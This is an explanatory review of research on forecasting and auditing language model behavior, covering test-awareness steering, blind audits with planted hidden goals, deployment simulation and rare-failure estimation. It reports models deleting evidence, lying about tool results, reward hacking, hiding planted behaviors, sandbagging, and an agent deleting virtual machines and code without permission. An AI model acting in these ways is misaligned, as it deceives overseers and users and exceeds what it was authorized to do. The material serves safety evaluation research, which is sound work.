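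When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had no known answer to check its results against. It tried 14 vectors, ten of which were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting texts. One, for example, was the activity for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activity for "The following is a real scenario".

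In the 100 tempting scenarios, the unsteered model never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention the test less often, and suppressing some of them also produced misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9 percent of the scenarios. In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had been leaking a company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence before a compliance check. It normally refused, but it deleted the files when one vector was suppressed. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal.

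When Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength, the model took no misaligned actions. Steering with the chosen vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even the steered model's highest rates were below those of the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which were about 11 percent in the tempting scenarios and over 40 percent in the research ones. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explains part, but not all, of the model's good behavior.

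Anthropic also checked whether the activity of some of these features, without steering, could predict behavior in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. So steering a feature can change a model's behavior even when the feature's activity barely helps predict which prompts will lead to misaligned responses.

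### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the steering on later models. Notes posted with *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* collect rates of misaligned behavior from the automated audits in Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Without steering | With recognition of tests suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | about 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 8% | 17.5% |
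| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Anthropic compared each steered model with earlier, unsteered models. The notes recommend comparing steered models with each other, because models in use seldom suspect that they are being tested. Opus 4.6's rate was a third lower than Opus 4.5's in the ordinary audit, but Opus 4.6 was hardly better when both were steered.

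The increase for Opus 4.6 came mainly from one vector. The other vectors and the random controls had substantially smaller effects, according to a passage from Anthropic's card for the model that appears in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. For Opus 4.7, the largest increase was in unprompted deception, such as presenting invented data, though the rate stayed below 2 percent. Anthropic found this moderately concerning because some of the model's honesty might depend on conditions that resemble a test.

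Steering can leave much of a model's recognition of a test in place, so the steered rates are not estimates of behavior in real use. In one highly unrealistic test of Opus 4.6, a tool that answers questions about activations found signs of unspoken recognition in 98 percent of cases before steering and 62 percent after. In real use, models may rarely show such recognition in the first place. Anthropic found signs of it in about 0.3 percent of Mythos Preview's responses in a sample of internal coding work.

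Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model remarks on tests significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on reading the model's internals rather than steering them. An AI investigator used a tool that describes activations in words, and searched transcripts for places where these descriptions differed from what the model wrote.

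Some of the descriptions suggested that the model had recognized a test without mentioning it, and it behaved well in some of these cases and badly in others. In one simulation, it spent many months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It handled this well and kept directing the user toward friends and a therapist, while the tool described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had recognized a test of whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway.

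These examples can't show how often either happens, because the investigator worked mostly on transcripts that monitoring had flagged, and the activations came from an early version of the model. They also don't show that recognition caused the behavior, since Anthropic reports no intervention to test this.

### What else steering might change

Anthropic notes in the Sonnet 4.5 card that a steered model may misbehave because steering changed something other than its belief about the test. A vector might combine recognition of tests with a disposition to behave well, so that suppressing it reduces both. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, whereas unsteered models usually discuss such an action before taking it.

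Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content may make a model less suspicious in general, and so easier to lead into a harmful task, even one it takes to be real. In Anthropic's automated audits, suppressing recognition of tests mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not make it pursue bad goals of its own. A general loss of suspicion would explain this pattern about as well as a belief that the situation is real.

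Anthropic replies that the pairs of contrasting texts don't mention good or bad behavior, and that the features don't appear to encode anything about ethics. It accepts that this makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out. The random controls show that a strong push in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause the effect, but they don't identify everything the effective vectors contain.

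*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* adds to the doubt. It reports a test of nine steering methods, including four from Anthropic's system cards, on the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked on Kimi, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness of being tested. A new method could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength. An evaluator who used the fiction-reality contrast might conclude that recognizing tests was hiding harmful behavior, while one who used the new method might conclude the opposite. The paper interprets the new method's vector as capturing the tendency to mention tests more than harmfulness itself.

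Another experiment edited a model's written reasoning instead of using vectors. In the discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing the passages about testing, after which covert misbehavior increased. This supports the claim that recognizing a test can restrain a model, at least when the model writes about it.

Changing the test may be simpler than changing the model. In the survey of models that preceded the Kimi experiment, removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models. The plausibility of the task also mattered more than the realism of the scenario. Anthropic likewise considers more realistic tests the main remedy.

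### Blind audits

In an audit, investigators search a model for problems they haven't been told about. If another group planted the problem, that group can check whether the investigators found it. Finding it amounts to predicting how the model will act in situations the investigators may never have tried.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. They had first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use to train language models. These flaws included a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it was unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward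 models.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behavior and searches of the training data. But the contest doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the same teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A fairer test would have given the weights and the data to different teams. Only one team had neither, so its failure may also have been partly bad luck.

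In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and opposing AI regulation. They planted each behavior in two ways, either with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit to the behavior. These combinations produced 56 models.

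The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The table gives its success rate over all 56 models for some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper AI | 58.0% |
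| Model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Model continues replies that a helper AI has begun | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model, by getting it to produce text in unusual formats, where its training against admitting the behavior may have less effect. Without the helper AI, these tools helped the agent little, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

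Tools that use the model's internals helped only with some models. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against admissions, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained on example conversations instead of documents, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against admissions, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering toward honesty did badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads.

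Internals did help the agent identify some planted behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In ordinary chat, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 attempts. It succeeded in 14 with a language model that answers questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two external tools.

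Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behavior. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated staff of different companies. The agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how it had been planted.

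The agent can also fail to interpret useful evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread behavioral evidence when another auditing program clearly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for flattery. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of both kinds of evidence.

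The best tool's lead also depends on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviors. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates above 80 percent. Such a model can produce text resembling its training documents, so the agent may be recovering the training data more than predicting behavior. On the hardest models, which learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

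Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a contest in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviors may be easier to find than problems that emerge from ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's activity. This would tend to favor the internal tools, but they still did worse than the best external ones.

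## Forecasts checked against deployed models

A developer can predict how often a model will misbehave in use, release it, and count how often it does. This checks predictions much as a blind audit does, but for behavior that nobody planted.

The most thorough test of this kind so far comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called deployment simulation and apply it to ChatGPT models in the GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

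1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using an AI grader with fixed instructions. The rate in the sample is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

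The forecast is phenomenological because it only extends an observed rate. Its advantage over most behavioral evaluations is that its sample resembles ordinary use, whereas developers usually pick test prompts for their difficulty.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of model misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

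Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered before the team saw the results. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out in retrospect what the method would have predicted.

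### What the simulation got right

Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know what will get worse. OpenAI usually judges this with a set of difficult prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and cover nine kinds of harmful content. Over the three launches, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

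Only four of those 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, where the simulation was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two. Across all 13 cases, the difficult prompts were wrong six times, three of them on extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not show a change, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

This is a better result than Rapacciuolo and colleagues got from the British atlases, where forecasts of changes were no better than chance.

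Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of behavior and launch, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast can produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

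The table shows some of the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
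| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's record. It also predicted that made-up facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. That average depends heavily on two common behaviors, because the simulation gained most on lying about tools and lost most on made-up facts. The simulation was closer than rates estimated from the difficult prompts for six of nine behaviors. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the team had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmation.

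A forecast of no change was hard to beat partly because GPT-5.4 often misbehaved about as much as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. This split favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also does not know beforehand which rates will change.

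The forecasts and outcomes also rely on the same grader. If it misses half of all lies, the predicted and observed rates of lying will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage.

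Calculator hacking was involved in both a success of the method and its largest failure. A retrospective test showed that an automated search of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found the behavior before release, even though it was absent from the GPT-5 conversations that the simulation started from. Old conversations can therefore bring out new behavior. But calculator hacking was the only new misbehavior the team knew of in ChatGPT over the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the method would find subtler ones.

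For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of three.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation of GPT-5.4, using conversations from its own users. Both simulations used the same model and software, so any difference between them came from the change in conversations. Any remaining difference between the second simulation and real use came from the simulated environment.

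The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects that the main fault, since fixed, was generating replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different results.

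OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make the method harder to trust, because a predicted jump in some behavior could be an artifact.

### How new the conditions were

Each simulation used conversations people had with the previous model in the same product a few months earlier, which is a relatively small change in conditions. The sample also left out business customers, outside developers, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file. So the finding that the change in conversations mattered little applies to ordinary chat, when the new model is similar to the old one. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate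 after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The model was new, but the method runs it instead of predicting its response. An ecologist could similarly release a new predator into a fenced sample of the old habitat. This is a sound way to learn how the predator behaves there, but it doesn't show how the habitat will change once the predator is everywhere. Likewise, the method doesn't show how people will change their requests once they know what the new model can do.

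The rate of a typical misbehavior also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which might reduce the forecasting error.

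The team tested one larger shift with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with the much older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three GPT-5 models wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast error rose to 2.44-fold, from 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts from the old conversations still identified which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The forecasts, much like the tree models, got worse as the inputs became less like those in use, but they remained somewhat useful. Outside researchers could run this version of the test on models from any developer.

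However, the grader uses a model's full reasoning to detect deception, and outsiders usually cannot see that reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behavior on WildChat was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers may face the same difficulty if models' reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

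Ordinary tests can differ from deployment because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2.

| Sign | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| It reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
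| It reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The model seems to have identified ordinary tests mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was usually trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These are averages over everyday conversations, most of them harmless. The few in which a model could do serious damage may look more like a test, which an average would hide. Such conversations may also be missing from the sample, since OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

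### Simulating an agent's tools

An AI coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and each call can change files or contact other computers. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could therefore cause the damage the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

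The researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a record of the original task, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they showed another AI a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would be picked 50 percent of the time.

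A simulated response can fool a judge and still differ from what the real tool would have returned. The record of the original task also helps less when the new model takes a different route. So the simulation is likely to be least accurate when the new model behaves most differently, which is when a forecast would be most useful. In the easiest case, where the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misaligned behavior were close to the real ones.

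OpenAI has used both versions of the method for later models, with few checks so far. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for ChatGPT and warned that some had significant biases. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that OpenAI had not scored those forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with what happened. A developer that keeps improving its method needs to keep a copy of the old version to check whether it worked.

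For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, so that errors affecting both equally would cancel out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that the new model would produce about 40 percent more disallowed sexual content and about 30 percent fewer false claims to have completed work than GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested many behaviors without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the predicted changes may be noise.

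OpenAI has partly checked the coding simulation against its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored staff use. In one case, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ended processes and removed working copies of code on three others without asking. Some of the simulation's tasks came from people already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was less of a forecast than the GPT-5.4 test. OpenAI has since run more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

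### The same instructions given to different models

OpenAI can copy the conditions of its own product, but other companies build products on the same models with their own instructions and tools. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where the behavior *B* depends on the model *M*, its surroundings *S* (such as instructions, memory and tools) and the context *C*, which includes who uses it and who supervises it. For example, a test of the model alone would give the same score to two hospitals that use it to answer questions about drug interactions, even if one passes each question straight to the model and the other instructs it to ask about allergies and current medicines first.

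Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four system prompts to see whether the instructions had the same effect on each model. If they did, a developer could measure the model once, measure the effect of the instructions once, and add the two. One of the prompts told the model to help users check its answers, for instance by stating its assumptions and how confident it was. Two people who did not know which prompt was used scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it did this. The table gives average scores for 12 questions that left out important details.

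| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on every question and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama's score fell, though the differences between its scores under the four prompts could be due to chance. The prompt's effect therefore depended on the model, and a developer could not have used its effect on one model to predict its effect on another.

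The experiment was small, used no tools or other software, and varied only the written instructions. GPT-4o is also much older than Claude Opus 4.7. In an illustrative conversation that Vishwarupe and colleagues print, GPT-4o does respond to the checking prompt by stating its assumptions and confidence, so the lack of any effect may depend on details of the setup.

The result is a problem for behavioral forecasts because a tester has to try each combination of model and instructions. In principle, a mechanistic account could do better. A system prompt is more text for the network to process, so a correct account of how the network follows instructions would cover untried prompts, but nobody has such an account for these models.

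### Explaining a web agent's failures from the inside

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tested how much current interpretability methods can explain about an agent working on live websites. The agent, which ran on the fairly small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a list of the actions available on the page at each step and had to choose one. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 steps, it named an action not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, when it could have clicked on "Shop".

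A probe on the model's activations predicted these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80 on tasks the probe was not trained on. Aghzal and colleagues did not compare it with a predictor based on outputs, such as the model's confidence. They then steered the model in the direction that a similar probe associated with valid actions. This corrected 85 percent of the errors and turned 7 percent of the valid choices into errors. An error counted as corrected if the new action was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

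The direction was partly tied to the layout of the prompt. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format, steering corrected only 58 percent of the errors. Both percentages are rough because, judging from the percentages themselves, the first test had only about 41 errors and the second about 31. Still, a change that should not affect the task weakened the method considerably, as a change of currency had weakened the ordinary probe in Huang and colleagues' price task.

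Attempts to find the mechanism did worse. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened or weakened many combinations of components, and the best combination corrected 8.9 percent of the errors. The list of actions influenced the model's choice, but they could not tell which features of the list led to an error. Scrambling the list often had no effect, because the model could copy an action from the record of its previous steps.

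The swap that worked for Huang and colleagues needs two prompts that differ in one known respect, which is also hard to set up in an agent's task. When Aghzal and colleagues removed a valid action that the model had chosen, the model made up an action in only 38 percent of cases. By the next step, the model chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28 percent of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages. The agent's actions had changed its inputs, so the researchers could no longer isolate the effect of removing the first action.

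Aghzal and colleagues studied failures they could already observe, and did not try to forecast how often a new model would fail in use. Neither their work nor OpenAI's accounts of deployment simulation include a forecast made from a model's internals before release and scored afterwards. Anthropic's steering experiments used internals before release but did not estimate rates in ordinary use. Researchers could test such a forecast using deployment simulation, which already has fixed categories, a grader and real rates to compare with. They could register rates predicted from internals alongside the simulated ones, and include the previous model's rates as a baseline forecast.

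## Extending measurements to rarer failures and to later models

Deployment simulation, like any test that counts failures in a sample, cannot measure failures too rare to appear in that sample. An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion trials. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a test that is far too small will almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

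The limit applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as those in the test. Suppose all 3,000 test prompts are in English, but a tenth of users' requests are in Welsh and the model fails on 1 in 20 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, five times the limit. The trials must also be independent. If a tester makes the 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an original, the test amounts to only 30 trials and the limit rises to almost 10 percent.

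### Fitting a curve to the riskiest prompts

Ordinary safety tests record only whether a reply was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that any one reply to it will be harmful. These estimates show which prompts are most likely to cause a failure, even when the test produces none.

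Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to rise as people send more prompts. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in a test and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the prompt's rarity, and extend the line to rarer prompts than any in the test. This assumes that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

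In the made-up example below, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁶) chance of drawing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Prompts sent | Chance that the worst prompt draws a harmful reply | Basis |
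|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

This choice of curve has some basis in extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. The theory shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples tend toward one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The forecast is still phenomenological, because the theory applies to extremes of many kinds, such as floods, and contains nothing about how a language model works.

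Jones and colleagues tested the tail fit on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using prompts that another model had written. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error across all settings corresponded to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail fit.

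In most of these tests, a "harmful reply" meant one particular sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many replies to each prompt and checked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases. They also forecast how likely a model would be, under the worst of many system prompts, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The tail fit again did better than the bell curve, but by less on the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative.

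The test and deployment prompts always came from the same source, and the deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but could not check this. It could fail if the worst prompts in deployment work differently from the ten worst in the test. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that a password makes the model obey any instruction. If no test prompt contains the password, the ten highest probabilities all come from ordinary persuasion, and the fitted line forecasts only how well ordinary persuasion will work.

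### Deducing a probability from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wants to estimate such risks without waiting for a failure or a near miss. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model and the detector has shown that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

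10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such output, which would take 2.7 million years at a billion runs a day. Testing the three conditions separately would take roughly a million runs per condition, or three million in all, to see each one about once. Estimating their rates precisely would take perhaps a hundred times more runs, which is still feasible.

The answer depends almost entirely on the conditions being independent. If they share a cause, each of the others might have an even chance of holding whenever the first does. The probability that all three hold would then be 10⁻⁶ × ½ × ½, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 250 billion times higher than if they were independent, even though each condition is no more common. A reliable estimate therefore requires good evidence about how the parts of the system interact.

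ARC hopes that understanding a network's structure can help in this way for any network. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time.

In symbols, let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *c* is one part of the input, called the context, and *x* is the rest, which varies at random. Averaging 1/ε² samples gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so with ε = 0.01 a tester would run 10,000 samples. The principle is that for every network design *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π of length at most *O*(|θ|), such that for every ε > 0 the estimator runs in time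 *O*(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²) and

E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random contexts, and the right side is the error that sampling would have. Without the random contexts, the explanation could simply contain the right answer.

*G* must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but roughly it means that *G* may not assume that the network treats untried inputs like the ones *G* has tried. Suppose the explanation implies an average output of 0, and *G* tries 100 of the roughly one million possible 20-bit inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would correct only for the 100 outputs it has seen and estimate about 0.0001. If the network in fact always outputs 1, this estimate is badly wrong, but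 ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, which *G* could use to reach the right answer. The rule makes more sense for a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because its behavior on tested inputs is then a poor guide to its behavior on the rest.

These explanations may be as long and as hard to read as the network, since they are not meant for people. ARC's approach therefore avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that a short explanation leaves out the exceptions. But someone would still have to find the explanation. In one version of the principle, an algorithm builds it during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. No one has proved either version in general. Even if one is true, it guarantees only that ARC's approach can match sampling in the worst case. ARC expects to do far better on trained networks because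 they have so much structure to exploit.

### Searching for inputs, and a result on random networks

Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose words or word fragments that a model would output with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, given random prompts of a specified kind, such as strings of English words or snippets of computer code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. They limited each estimation method to the computing power needed for 65,536 runs, so simple sampling would nearly always have failed to produce the chosen word or fragment.

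The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected for testing those inputs more often than they normally occur. Suppose a model outputs a certain word only when the prompt ends with a particular pair of tokens, which happens once in ten million prompts. If a search finds the pair, researchers can sample prompts so that half end with it, and the model will output the word for half the sample. The pair is five million times more common in this sample than usual, so the researchers divide one half by five million and recover the true rate of one in ten million.

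Other methods were designed to avoid the search. The better one recorded the model's final activations on ordinary prompts and split each set of activations into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which assumes the two are independent, and counted how many of the billions of artificial combinations would produce the rare output. This method beat simple sampling but did worse than the searches. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

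This is evidence against the particular shortcut Wu and Hilton tried, not against mechanistic estimates in general. The shortcut was partly a fitted model, since it began with a sample of activations. But the searches could probably have done even better. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions more advanced search methods that the researchers did not try because they were more interested in the alternatives to search.

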